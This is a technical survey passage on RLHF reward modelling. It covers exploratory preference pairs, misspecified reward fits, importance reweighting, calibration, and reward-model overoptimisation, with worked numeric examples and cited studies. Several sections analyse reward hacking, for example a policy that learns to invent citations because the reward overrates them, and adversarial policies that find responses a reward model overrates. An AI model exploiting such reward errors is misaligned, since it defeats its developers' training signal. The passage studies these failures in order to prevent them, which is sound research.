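If the reward model can represent the true reward, the mix of pairs doesn't change what it learns in the long run, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. The true reward predicts every preference frequency correctly, so it minimises the loss whether 1% or 50% of the pairs are exploratory. The connections can be indirect. For example, labels on A against B and on B against C determine the reward gap between A and C. The mix still affects how quickly the estimates become precise.

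If the reward model can't represent the true reward, no setting of its parameters matches all the preference frequencies. The fitted model is then a compromise, and pairs that appear more often in the data have more influence on it.

### A reward that rises and then falls

Suppose the responses to a prompt differ only in the number of worked examples, $x$, and the true reward is $4x-x^2$. An answer with one example has a reward of 3, one with two has 4, and one with four has 0 because it is tedious to read. The reward model is a straight line, $r(x)=wx$, so it can learn that more examples are better or that fewer are better, but not that two is best.

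The current policy writes one or two examples, so its informative on-policy pairs compare $x=1$ with $x=2$. The true gap is 1, and the answer with two examples wins 73% of the time. A slope of $w=1$ reproduces this frequency exactly. Now add an equal number of exploratory pairs that compare $x=1$ with $x=4$. The true gap is $-3$, so the answer with four examples wins only 5% of the time. The best slope satisfies

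$$\big[\sigma(w)-\sigma(1)\big]+3\,\big[\sigma(3w)-\sigma(-3)\big]=0,$$

which gives $w\approx-0.53$. The brackets contain the errors in the two predicted probabilities. The error on the exploratory pair counts three times because its feature difference is three times as large. The fit therefore accepts an error of 36 percentage points on the on-policy pair to keep the error on the exploratory pair down to 12.

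| Reward model and training pairs | Slope | Predicted chance that 2 beats 1 (true: 0.73) | Predicted chance that 1 beats 4 (true: 0.95) | Highest-scoring answer and its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, on-policy pairs only | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.05 | $x=4$, reward 0 |
| Line, 5% exploratory pairs | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.20 | $x=4$, reward 0 |
| Line, 50% exploratory pairs | $-0.53$ | 0.37 | 0.83 | $x=1$, reward 3 |
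| Curve, any mixture of both pairs | – | 0.73 | 0.95 | $x=2$, reward 4 |

Even a small share of exploratory pairs has a visible effect, and the slope turns negative once they exceed about 15% of the data.

The exploratory pairs make the straight-line model worse on the current policy's own answers, but the on-policy fit causes more harm once a policy is optimised against it. Suppose the reference policy writes one example about as often as two, and writes four examples once in a million answers. With $w=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy for the on-policy fit under the KL penalty writes four examples 99.9% of the time, for a true reward close to 0. The mixed fit leads to a policy that nearly always writes one example, for a true reward of about 3.

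Adding $x^2$ as a second feature removes the conflict. With $r(x)=w_1x+w_2x^2$, the on-policy pair requires $w_1+3w_2=1$ and the exploratory pair requires $3w_1+15w_2=-3$. The only solution is $w_1=4$ and $w_2=-1$, which is the true curve. The on-policy pairs alone don't determine the weights, because $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$ fits them just as well but ranks four examples above one. The flexible model therefore needs the exploratory pairs, even though they reverse the straight line's ranking of the policy's usual answers.

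Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the general result for DPO. With unlimited labels, the reward implied by the trained policy minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'}n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{x,y,y'}\big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times labellers compared the two responses, $p^*$ is the true preference probability and $p^{\,r}$ is the predicted one. The same expression describes any reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because the expected loss equals this sum plus a constant.

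In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and using it to raise the first response's implied reward lowers that of the second, the best response, by about the same amount. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit raises the first response's implied reward by 1 to match the true gap between those two, which lowers the second's by 1. It then predicts that the first response beats the second 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the fit ranks the best response first but reverses the order of the other two.

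It is hard to say how closely a real reward model resembles the straight line. A network with billions of parameters can represent very complicated rewards, but if only its last layer is trained, on frozen features, it can represent far fewer. The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail. If labellers judge exploratory pairs partly at random, as in the noise example of the previous section, even a perfectly flexible reward model cannot fit the frequencies on both kinds of pair, because no single set of rewards matches them.

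If exploratory responses usually lose and share a habit of phrasing, the reward model may also learn to penalise that habit. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar risk, that reward models trained on responses from stronger models may learn superficial features of those responses. Comparisons between two exploratory responses would help, because the shared habit cancels out of the feature difference.

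### Reweighting the comparisons

In 2023, the Llama 2 team warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if it isn't trained on responses from the latest policy. The usual remedy is to collect new labels, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights the old ones instead.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited comparisons from the starting policy $\pi_0$, ordinary fitting then finds the best approximation for $\pi_0$'s responses. After training has changed the policy to $\pi$, a different approximation would generally fit $\pi$'s responses better. They call the ordinary fit inconsistent because more comparisons from $\pi_0$ would never remove the difference between the two approximations.

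Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each comparison by how much likelier the new policy is to produce that pair:

$$\omega(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The labeller's choice probabilities cancel in this ratio. The average weighted loss on the old pairs equals the average unweighted loss on pairs from the new policy, so training with these weights converges to the same fit as training on the new policy's pairs, without new labels.

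Weighting also increases the estimation error. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds $W$, the error is at most $W$ times the bound for ordinary training. The main terms of this bound usually shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a maximum weight of 10 requires about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

The first test of the method used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a wavy true reward and a reward network with only four hidden units. With ordinary training, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's own samples as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Refitting the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples made it more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best reward after three stages.

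In the language-model experiments, the starting policy generated 278,496 pairs, and a separate reward model labelled them by always choosing the response it scored higher. The table shows how often that labelling model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the dataset's reference answer. The baseline is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest model, where it is a PPO variant called GRPO.

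| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The win rate also rose from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the summaries. These large gains are weak evidence for importance weighting because the method also changes the KL penalty, which at each stage measures distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting policy. In a single-seed ablation on Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

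The weights in the language-model runs were also almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues capped the probability ratio at 10 by replacing its denominator with a mixture of the old and new distributions, then raised it to the power 0.001 to limit the variance of the weights. No weight could therefore exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that the new policy was $e^{50}$ times less likely to produce than the old one would still have a weight of 0.95. Powers of up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no upward trend as the weighting became stronger.

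The ablations did not include a reward model refitted with equal weights. Such a model might have produced much of the remaining gain, since its errors would differ somewhat from the old model's and the policy would have to stop exploiting the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues measured reward-model accuracy only in the toy problem, so the language-model results don't show whether refitting with equal weights would have been enough to produce much of that gain.

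### What weights would do to exploratory pairs

When only the second response comes from a different policy, the weight that restores the on-policy distribution is

$$\omega=\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_2(y_2\mid x)}.$$

In the straight-line reward example, suppose the current policy writes two examples in half of its answers and four in one answer out of a thousand, while the second policy writes two or four equally often. The pair (1, 2) then has a weight of 1 and the pair (1, 4) a weight of 0.002. These weights remove nearly everything that the exploratory labels contributed, so the fitted slope returns from $-0.53$ to 0.97. The reward model is again accurate on the current policy's usual answers, but it also favours four examples again.

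Those labels remain in the dataset, however. If training does lead the policy to give four examples, recomputing the weights makes the pair (1, 4) dominant, and the slope falls to about $-1$. Developers can therefore use exploratory labels to correct the reward model after the policy has changed, without collecting new labels.

For long responses, the weights become too variable to use directly. One measure of this is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of pairs divided by the average squared weight. In the earlier temperature example, every token had three candidates with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the second response is sampled at $T=1.25$, the average squared weight is 1.025 for each token and multiplies across tokens. It reaches 12 over 100 tokens, so 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 800. Over 500 tokens, it reaches about 290,000. At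 $T=2$, it is 34 million after 100 tokens.

Best-of-16 sampling has a similar problem. When each individual response is improbable, a response at the median of the policy's reward distribution has a weight of 2,048, while one at the top has a weight of 1/16. A few mediocre responses that happened to score highest among their 16 samples would dominate the fit.

Keeping ordinary samples in the mixture limits the variance. If half of the second responses come from the current policy, the denominator is at least half of $\pi(y_2\mid x)$, so no weight can exceed 2. The effective sample size is then at least half the number of pairs. Exploratory responses that the current policy almost never gives still have weights close to zero.

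All these calculations require the probability with which each response was generated, a requirement that Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation. Developers can record this probability for a known checkpoint and temperature, but often can't recover it for public datasets that combine many models. For best-of-$n$ responses, they would also have to estimate where each one ranks among the policy's possible answers. *Weighted Preference Optimization*, an earlier method, weights by the current policy's probability alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the original policy gave every response the same probability.

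*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on off-policy preferences and, during PPO, repeatedly adapts it to unlabelled responses from the current policy, without using density ratios. In its experiments, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model. Unlabelled responses show where the policy has moved, but not whether people like the new answers. In the straight-line example, a thousand unlabelled answers with four examples would not show that the slope should be negative.

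### Which pairs to test on

The fifty-fifty fit ranks every exploratory pair correctly and every on-policy pair incorrectly. Its accuracy is therefore 100% on a test set of exploratory pairs, 50% on an equal mixture and 0% on on-policy pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining accuracy relative to a distribution of response pairs. During policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading.

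Exploratory test pairs tend to make a reward model look better than it is, because the gap in quality between the two responses is often wide. Suppose the typical on-policy gap is 0.5 and the reward model estimates it with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.5. The model then ranks 63% of these pairs correctly. If exploratory pairs have a gap of 4, it ranks 91% of them correctly, even though the standard deviation of its error doubles to 3.

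Label noise also makes measured accuracy higher on pairs with larger reward gaps. A perfect reward model matches only 73% of the labels at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. Overall accuracy can therefore rise just because developers added exploratory pairs to the test set. Reporting accuracy separately for each source of pairs, or for pairs with similar estimated gaps, avoids this problem.

Optimisation favours responses with high scores, so a reward model's accuracy on those matters as well as its accuracy on the current policy's typical responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate the effect for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a learned reward that has the same distribution but may put responses in the wrong order. The best policy under the KL penalty weights each learned score $u$ in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of the scores gets 63% of the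 weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.008%. In their calculations, a reward model that correctly ranks only the best 10% of responses leads to nearly the best achievable win rate at moderate distances from the reference policy.

This is a reason to test reward models on pairs of very good responses, which ordinary sampling rarely produces. Exploration could produce such pairs, but only if the exploring policy finds good answers. If it finds mostly strange and bad ones, the test set will cover the part of the reward scale that matters least in this calculation.

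Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that if the learned reward and the true reward differ only on responses that the starting policy almost never gives, policy-gradient training on either reward produces nearly the same policy for a limited time. This holds even with exact gradients, because each response's direct contribution to the update is proportional to its probability. In the worked-examples case, the on-policy fit badly overrates an answer with a probability of one in a million. The closed form makes that answer dominant, but policy-gradient training might hardly move towards it.

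The guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. With features of length at most 1, the starting probability it allows shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of training time. The proof also assumes a simple policy with fixed features and a single prompt. Even so, it gives a reason to weight test pairs by how likely the policy is to reach them during training. Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that account for which ranking errors harm optimisation. These usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

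### Calibration and the optimistic bonus

The fifty-fifty linear fit ranks every exploratory pair correctly, but its predictions on those pairs are 12 points too cautious. Its calibration error over the mixture is 0.24.

An optimistic bonus makes some predictions too favourable by design. Consider a prompt with two responses, A and B. In $n$ comparisons, B wins a share $\hat p$ of the time. Write $g$ for the fitted reward of B minus that of A. Without a bonus, the fit sets $\sigma(g)=\hat p$. The anchored bonus from the earlier section, with weight $\kappa$, changes with B's reward at the rate $\kappa\,(\pi_r(B)-\pi_a(B))$, where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the fitted reward and $\pi_a$ is the anchor. If the loss is a sum over comparisons, the fit becomes

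$$\sigma(g)=\hat p+\frac{\kappa}{n}\big(\pi_r(B)-\pi_a(B)\big).$$

Suppose $\kappa=2$ and the fitted policy gives B a probability 0.5 higher than the anchor does. After 10 comparisons that split evenly, the reward model predicts a 60% chance for B instead of 50%. After 1,000 such comparisons, it predicts 50.1%. With no comparisons and the same probability gap, B's reward can increase without limit.

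Many implementations average the loss over comparisons instead of summing it. This removes the factor $1/n$ from the bias, so a constant bonus weight leaves a constant bias however many labels are collected. At weights as small as XPO's $10^{-5}$, the direct bias on a labelled pair is negligible. With a larger bonus, a separate reward model fitted to the same labels without the bonus would be needed to estimate the responses' true quality.

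Calibration affects training because policy-gradient methods use the size of the reward as well as the ranking. *SWE-RM* (2025), a reward model for software-engineering agents, scores an attempt with its probability of success. If attempts scored 0.9 succeed only 70% of the time, the extra 0.2 strengthens the push towards those attempts. An equal error on every response to a prompt would cancel from the expected update, so the harm comes from errors that differ between kinds of response. If the error differs between exploratory and ordinary responses, training will shift probability between them even when they are equally good.

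### Calibration and uncertainty on new data

*RewardUQ* trained reward models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. It compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small output networks, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, random dropout in a DPO-trained policy, and a Bayesian linear output layer. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10. The paper had selected training settings with an error of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback, so calibration remained fairly good on the new data.

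None of the four methods was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and methods that relied on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. The models were also evaluated with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. Gains on this score shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. But its calibration diagrams show that the smaller models were also slightly overconfident on the few pairs where they made confident predictions.

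Each method also gave an upper and a lower bound for every preference probability. The average violation of these bounds was typically below 0.04, but a low violation doesn't show that the bounds are useful, since bounds of 0 and 1 would never be violated. The bounds are also wider than necessary because the calculation adds the uncertainties of the two responses' rewards. Two nearly identical answers in an unfamiliar style can each have a very uncertain reward, even though the difference between their rewards is almost certainly small. The norm $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ avoids this problem by measuring the uncertainty of the difference.

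RewardBench differs from the training datasets in its prompts and labelling as well as its responses, so *RewardUQ* doesn't show what happens when only the policy changes, or whether the bounds widen on exploratory responses.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which have their own output layer, with implicit ones, which use the implicit reward of a DPO-style policy. Both kinds were trained on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit models lost more accuracy than the explicit ones under token-level changes to the responses, but did about as well or better when the subject area changed. This is a concern for the optimistic methods built on DPO, because their exploratory responses may express familiar content in unfamiliar words.

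*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the closest measurement of calibration on a changing policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a model from their own company that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They fitted a two-parameter calibration to 1,024 answers by four other language models, froze it, and used the calibrated probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. They checked these probabilities on all 25,600 answers that the policy produced during training. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a judge that used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities from the ordinary next-token output.

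| Answers | Error of the company's model | Error of the next-token judge |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, used to fit the calibration | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| The policy's own answers during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |

Two judges seemed about equally well calibrated on the other models' answers but differed widely in calibration on the policy's own. Part of the increase may come from the different set of problems. The company's model consistently underestimated the policy's accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the gap did not grow over 100 training steps.

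The result was worse on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The company's model predicted an average success rate of 28% on these problems when the true rate was 17%, and its calibration error was 0.11. Its ranking of answers was affected less than its calibration, and it still had an 89% chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Exploratory responses could cause similar miscalibration, since they too may succeed much less often than the answers used for calibration.

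Calibration fitted on one subject can increase error on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the adjustment fitted on mathematics to four other subjects. In all four, it reduced the error of the company's model but increased that of the next-token judge, in one case from 0.199 to 0.300. About 100 labels from programming problems reduced the error of the company's model on that subject from 0.142 to 0.090.

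Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the company's model as the reward and to 75.5% with the next-token judge. The 95% interval for this 1.3-point difference ran from $-0.5$ to $+3.1$ points. In 57% of the training groups, all eight answers to the prompt were right or all were wrong, so a better reward could make little difference there. These experiments concern correctness, which a program can check, so the results may not carry over to human preferences.

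*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that calibration can fail even when the prompts stay the same, because a new policy's style interacts with the judge's biases. It offers a test that developers could apply to each new policy. They would collect trusted labels for a sample of the policy's responses and check whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, they should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute quality levels for that policy.

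If every preference pair lists the exploring response first, the average error shows whether the reward model overrates or underrates exploring responses. In a randomly ordered set, errors average to zero however bad the reward model is, because reversing a pair reverses the sign of its error. With 100 labels, the average has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,500 labels.

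## Overoptimisation when the training data include exploratory pairs

Policy training makes responses with high learned rewards more likely, including those whose rewards are too high. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the responses it was tested on and still make the policy trained against it worse.

### Two reward errors and a KL term

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the same quantity computed with the learned reward $\hat r$. For any comparison policy $\pi_c$ and any trained policy $\hat\pi$, adding and subtracting $\hat r$ inside each average gives

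$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*]+\hat J(\pi_c)-\hat J(\hat\pi).$$

Xiong and colleagues prove this as their first lemma. If $\hat\pi$ is the optimal policy for $\hat r$, the last difference equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\hat\pi)$. When $\pi_c$ is the best policy, this gives the identity in the background section. Stopping training earlier makes the last difference larger but usually also reduces the error on the learned policy's responses.

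Reward errors that average to zero on the comparison policy's responses can have a positive average on the learned policy's. Suppose the errors are unrelated to quality and normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with a standard deviation of $s=0.3$. The best policy, which is the comparison here, selects only on true reward, so the average error on its responses is zero. The learned policy multiplies each response's weight by an extra $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so its average error is $s^2/\beta$, or 0.9 at $\beta=0.1$. The KL term offsets half of this, which leaves a shortfall of 0.45.

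This error is also harder to bound. Xiong and colleagues point out that the same dataset determines both the reward errors and the policy that selects on them, so the usual error bounds for a policy chosen in advance don't apply.

Random noise alone wouldn't make the true reward fall. In the example, the learned policy has the same average true reward as the best policy and falls short only because its KL penalty is larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), derives a similar result: with independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward keeps rising with the learned reward, only more slowly. But they observed the true reward fall, so some errors must have been larger or more systematic among the responses that optimisation reached.

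In their experiments, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the part of the human labeller. It labelled pairs from the starting policy, and smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of these labels. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-c\log d),$$

where $a$ and $c$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold reward is back at its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and under the reinforcement learning formula at about 7.4 times. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward, while a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

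These curves are dated in that they describe a single, fixed reward model, but the pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across methods and model sizes.

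Whether exploration could help depends on how often the initial policy produces the responses that the reward overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed rewards in a small exact model. The first overrates poor outputs that are initially rare, and optimising it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start. On-policy pairs would soon include the common output, but they would probably miss the rare ones until the policy had already moved towards them.

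### How labels could correct an overestimate

Suppose one answer in a thousand from the reference policy contains an invented citation. The true reward of these answers is 2 points lower than that of ordinary answers, but the reward model scores them 1 point higher. At $\beta=0.1$, 96% of answers from the optimal policy under these scores contain an invented citation.

Exploration could prevent this as follows:

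1. An exploring policy produces invented citations in 10% of its answers. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 100 then compare such an answer with an ordinary one, whereas 1,000 on-policy pairs would contain about two such comparisons.
2. Labellers prefer the invented citation 12% of the time, although the reward model predicted 73%.
3. Refitting the reward model turns the score gap from $+1$ to about $-2$.
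4. The next policy almost never invents a citation, and the developers never deploy the one that would have.

The correction takes few labels. With 20 comparisons, the chance that labellers would prefer the invented citation in at least half of them is about 3 in 100,000.

Ordinary online training can make the same correction one round later. When the policy invents citations in 96% of its answers, about 8% of on-policy pairs still compare an answer that has invented citations with an ordinary one, which is enough to reverse the gap. But with a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.05$, the policy invents citations almost every time, and only about four on-policy pairs in a million contain that comparison. Drawing the second response from the reference policy would put it in nearly every pair. Exploration can therefore help both before the policy reaches an overrated kind of response and after it has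 stopped producing anything else.

### When the correction fails

The labels must come from people, or from a judge that doesn't share the reward model's error. If the flawed reward model labels the new pairs by sampling from its own predicted probabilities, the invented citation wins 73% of the time and the fitted gap stays at $+1$. If it always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, the invented citation wins every comparison and the gap grows.

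For this reason, Xiong and colleagues classify reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model as offline learning, even though the policy keeps generating new responses. Labels from a learned reward model can still improve a policy, perhaps because reward models generalise better than policies do, but these labels can't reveal errors in the reward model that produced them.

A second reward model may be able to detect responses that the first overrates. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B gave high scores to answers without punctuation. When one reward model overrated a response, the others rarely did, and neither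 of the two Nemotron models overrated the responses that the other did. This is encouraging for using an independent judge, although the method can't find responses that both of its reward models overrate.

The number of rounds matters because the last policy update comes after the last labels. If that update changes the policy a lot, many of the deployed policy's responses will be unlike any that were judged. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm reduces this risk by keeping the policy from every round and choosing the best on a validation set. This can catch an overestimate only if the validation scores come from a trusted judge and cover each policy's own responses.

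The last reward fit should also omit any optimistic bonus. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that the bonus inflates uncertain rewards. After the last round, no new labels can correct this inflation before deployment. Xiong and colleagues fit the main agent's reward without a bonus in every round and leave exploration to the second policy.

Finally, a reward model with too little capacity can fit exploratory pairs at the expense of the policy's usual answers, as the worked-examples case in the previous section showed. If the policy would never have moved towards the exploratory responses, the fit to its usual answers gets worse for no benefit.

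### Optimism while collecting, pessimism while optimising

Suppose the true reward of each response is within $u(x,y)$ of the fitted reward, with both measured relative to their averages under the reference policy. An optimistic method adds $u$ to the fitted reward, and a pessimistic method subtracts it.

With the optimistic reward, $r^*-\hat r$ is never positive, so the comparison policy's responses add nothing to the shortfall. The shortfall is then at most twice the average $u$ on the learned policy's responses. With the pessimistic reward, $\hat r-r^*$ is never positive, so the shortfall is at most twice the average $u$ on the comparison policy's responses. Xiong and colleagues prove the pessimistic bound for learning from a fixed dataset.

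During collection, labellers judge the optimistic policy's responses, so the uncertainty in its bound shrinks with every round. The pessimistic bound is more useful at deployment because it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the learned policy's own responses. It still requires low uncertainty about the best policy's responses, which exploration can provide. In the earlier two-feature example, the labels covered length but not correctness, so pessimism would give little reason to move the policy towards more correct answers until labellers had compared right answers with wrong ones.

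Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both versions from a reward model that gives a distribution of possible rewards for each response. The effective reward to use in the KL-penalised objective is

$$\tilde r=\pm\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big],$$

with plus signs for optimism and minus signs for pessimism. The optimistic version comes from averaging over the possible rewards in a Bayesian model of the policy. The pessimistic one assumes an adversary who may replace the reward distribution with a worse one but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formulas reduce to $\mu+\sigma^2/2\beta$ and $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$.

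The table applies them at $\beta=0.1$ to a geometry problem with a familiar algebraic answer and an unfamiliar geometric proof.

| Response | Mean and standard deviation | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic answer | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| Geometric proof, before labelling | 1.8 ± 0.3 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| Geometric proof, if labellers like it | 2.2 ± 0.1 | 2.25 | 2.15 |
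| Geometric proof, if they don't | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

Before labelling, an optimistic policy favours the proof and a pessimistic one favours the algebraic answer. A system can collect comparisons with the optimistic policy and deploy the pessimistic one. If labellers prefer the proof, the pessimistic policy switches to it.

Hahami and colleagues recommend only the pessimistic version because they aim to prevent reward hacking. Their paper is theoretical and shows that three common ways of combining reward models are special cases or approximations of this version. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, a very small $\beta$ gives the lowest score, and the normal approximation gives the average minus a multiple of the variance.

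The approximation can be very inaccurate when the reward models split into two groups. Suppose eight of ten score a response at 1 and two score it at $-1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact pessimistic reward is $-0.84$, but the approximation gives about $-3$, well below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores are too little data to estimate much about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five reward models.

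Pessimism also depends on uncertain responses tending to be worse. Bukharin and colleagues measured the disagreement between two reward models on ordinary samples and on responses from their adversarial policy. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was $-0.05$ on the ordinary samples and $-0.70$ on the adversarial ones. Subtracting uncertainty may therefore mostly add noise among ordinary responses, and help only once the policy starts to produce unusual ones. The adversarial policy targeted responses that the second model scored low, so the correlation could be much weaker on good exploratory responses.

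*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) first chooses informative data, then computes a pessimistic policy that maximises the lowest reward consistent with a confidence region around the fitted parameters. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* introduced VPO, which uses the sign of a bonus to switch between optimism for online training and pessimism for a fixed dataset. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes an existing reward model to be pessimistic, after which a policy can perform well without a KL penalty, but its experiments use only fixed datasets.

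### Repeated rounds without deliberate exploration

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how far fresh on-policy labels reduce overoptimisation. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the learned reward models had 70 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled them. A newly trained reward model then guided 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty of $\beta=0.0001$. Nearly every configuration was run with eight random seeds.

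They varied three parts of the procedure:

- **The comparisons.** The reward model learned from the latest round only, from all rounds together, or from a sample of all rounds that kept the total constant.
- **The reward.** The policy optimised the latest reward model, the average or minimum score of all the reward models so far, or a single model with their averaged weights.
- **The starting point.** Each round's policy training began from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from an interpolation between the previous starting point and the policy trained from it.

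The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round when the reward model was trained on all the comparisons and each round began with a fresh start. Gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. The first-round policy's gold reward turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. With a fresh start each round, the fourth-round policies' gold reward stayed positive in that range, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on.

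Average rewards showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, this discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence, once the policy had moved beyond the responses in the training data.

Combining all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the advantage probably comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Since the number of comparisons was the same, the improvement presumably came from which responses were labelled.

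At 70 million parameters, combining reward models didn't clearly improve on using the latest one. At 160 million, the average and the minimum had come close by the fourth round to the result from combining all the comparisons.

Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. Runs that continued from the latest policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Interpolation steadily improved results on average but could not recover the most badly overoptimised runs. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable.

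This reset makes the study a slightly unusual baseline. Both responses came from the latest policy, so there was no deliberate exploration. But the restarted policy was again far from those responses, and its reward model had already been trained on labels for the kind of text that optimisation tends to reach. This gave the restarted policy one of the benefits that exploration is supposed to provide. Continuing from the latest policy, which is closer to the usual online loop, did much worse.

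The distances are also far larger than those of most exploring policies. Best-of-16 sampling moves at most 1.84 nats from the current policy, while the first-round collapse occurred beyond 200 nats. Gao and colleagues stress that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain. But pairs collected near the starting policy are still unlikely to include the responses that cause such a collapse. Including them would require collecting new labels as the policy changes over several rounds.

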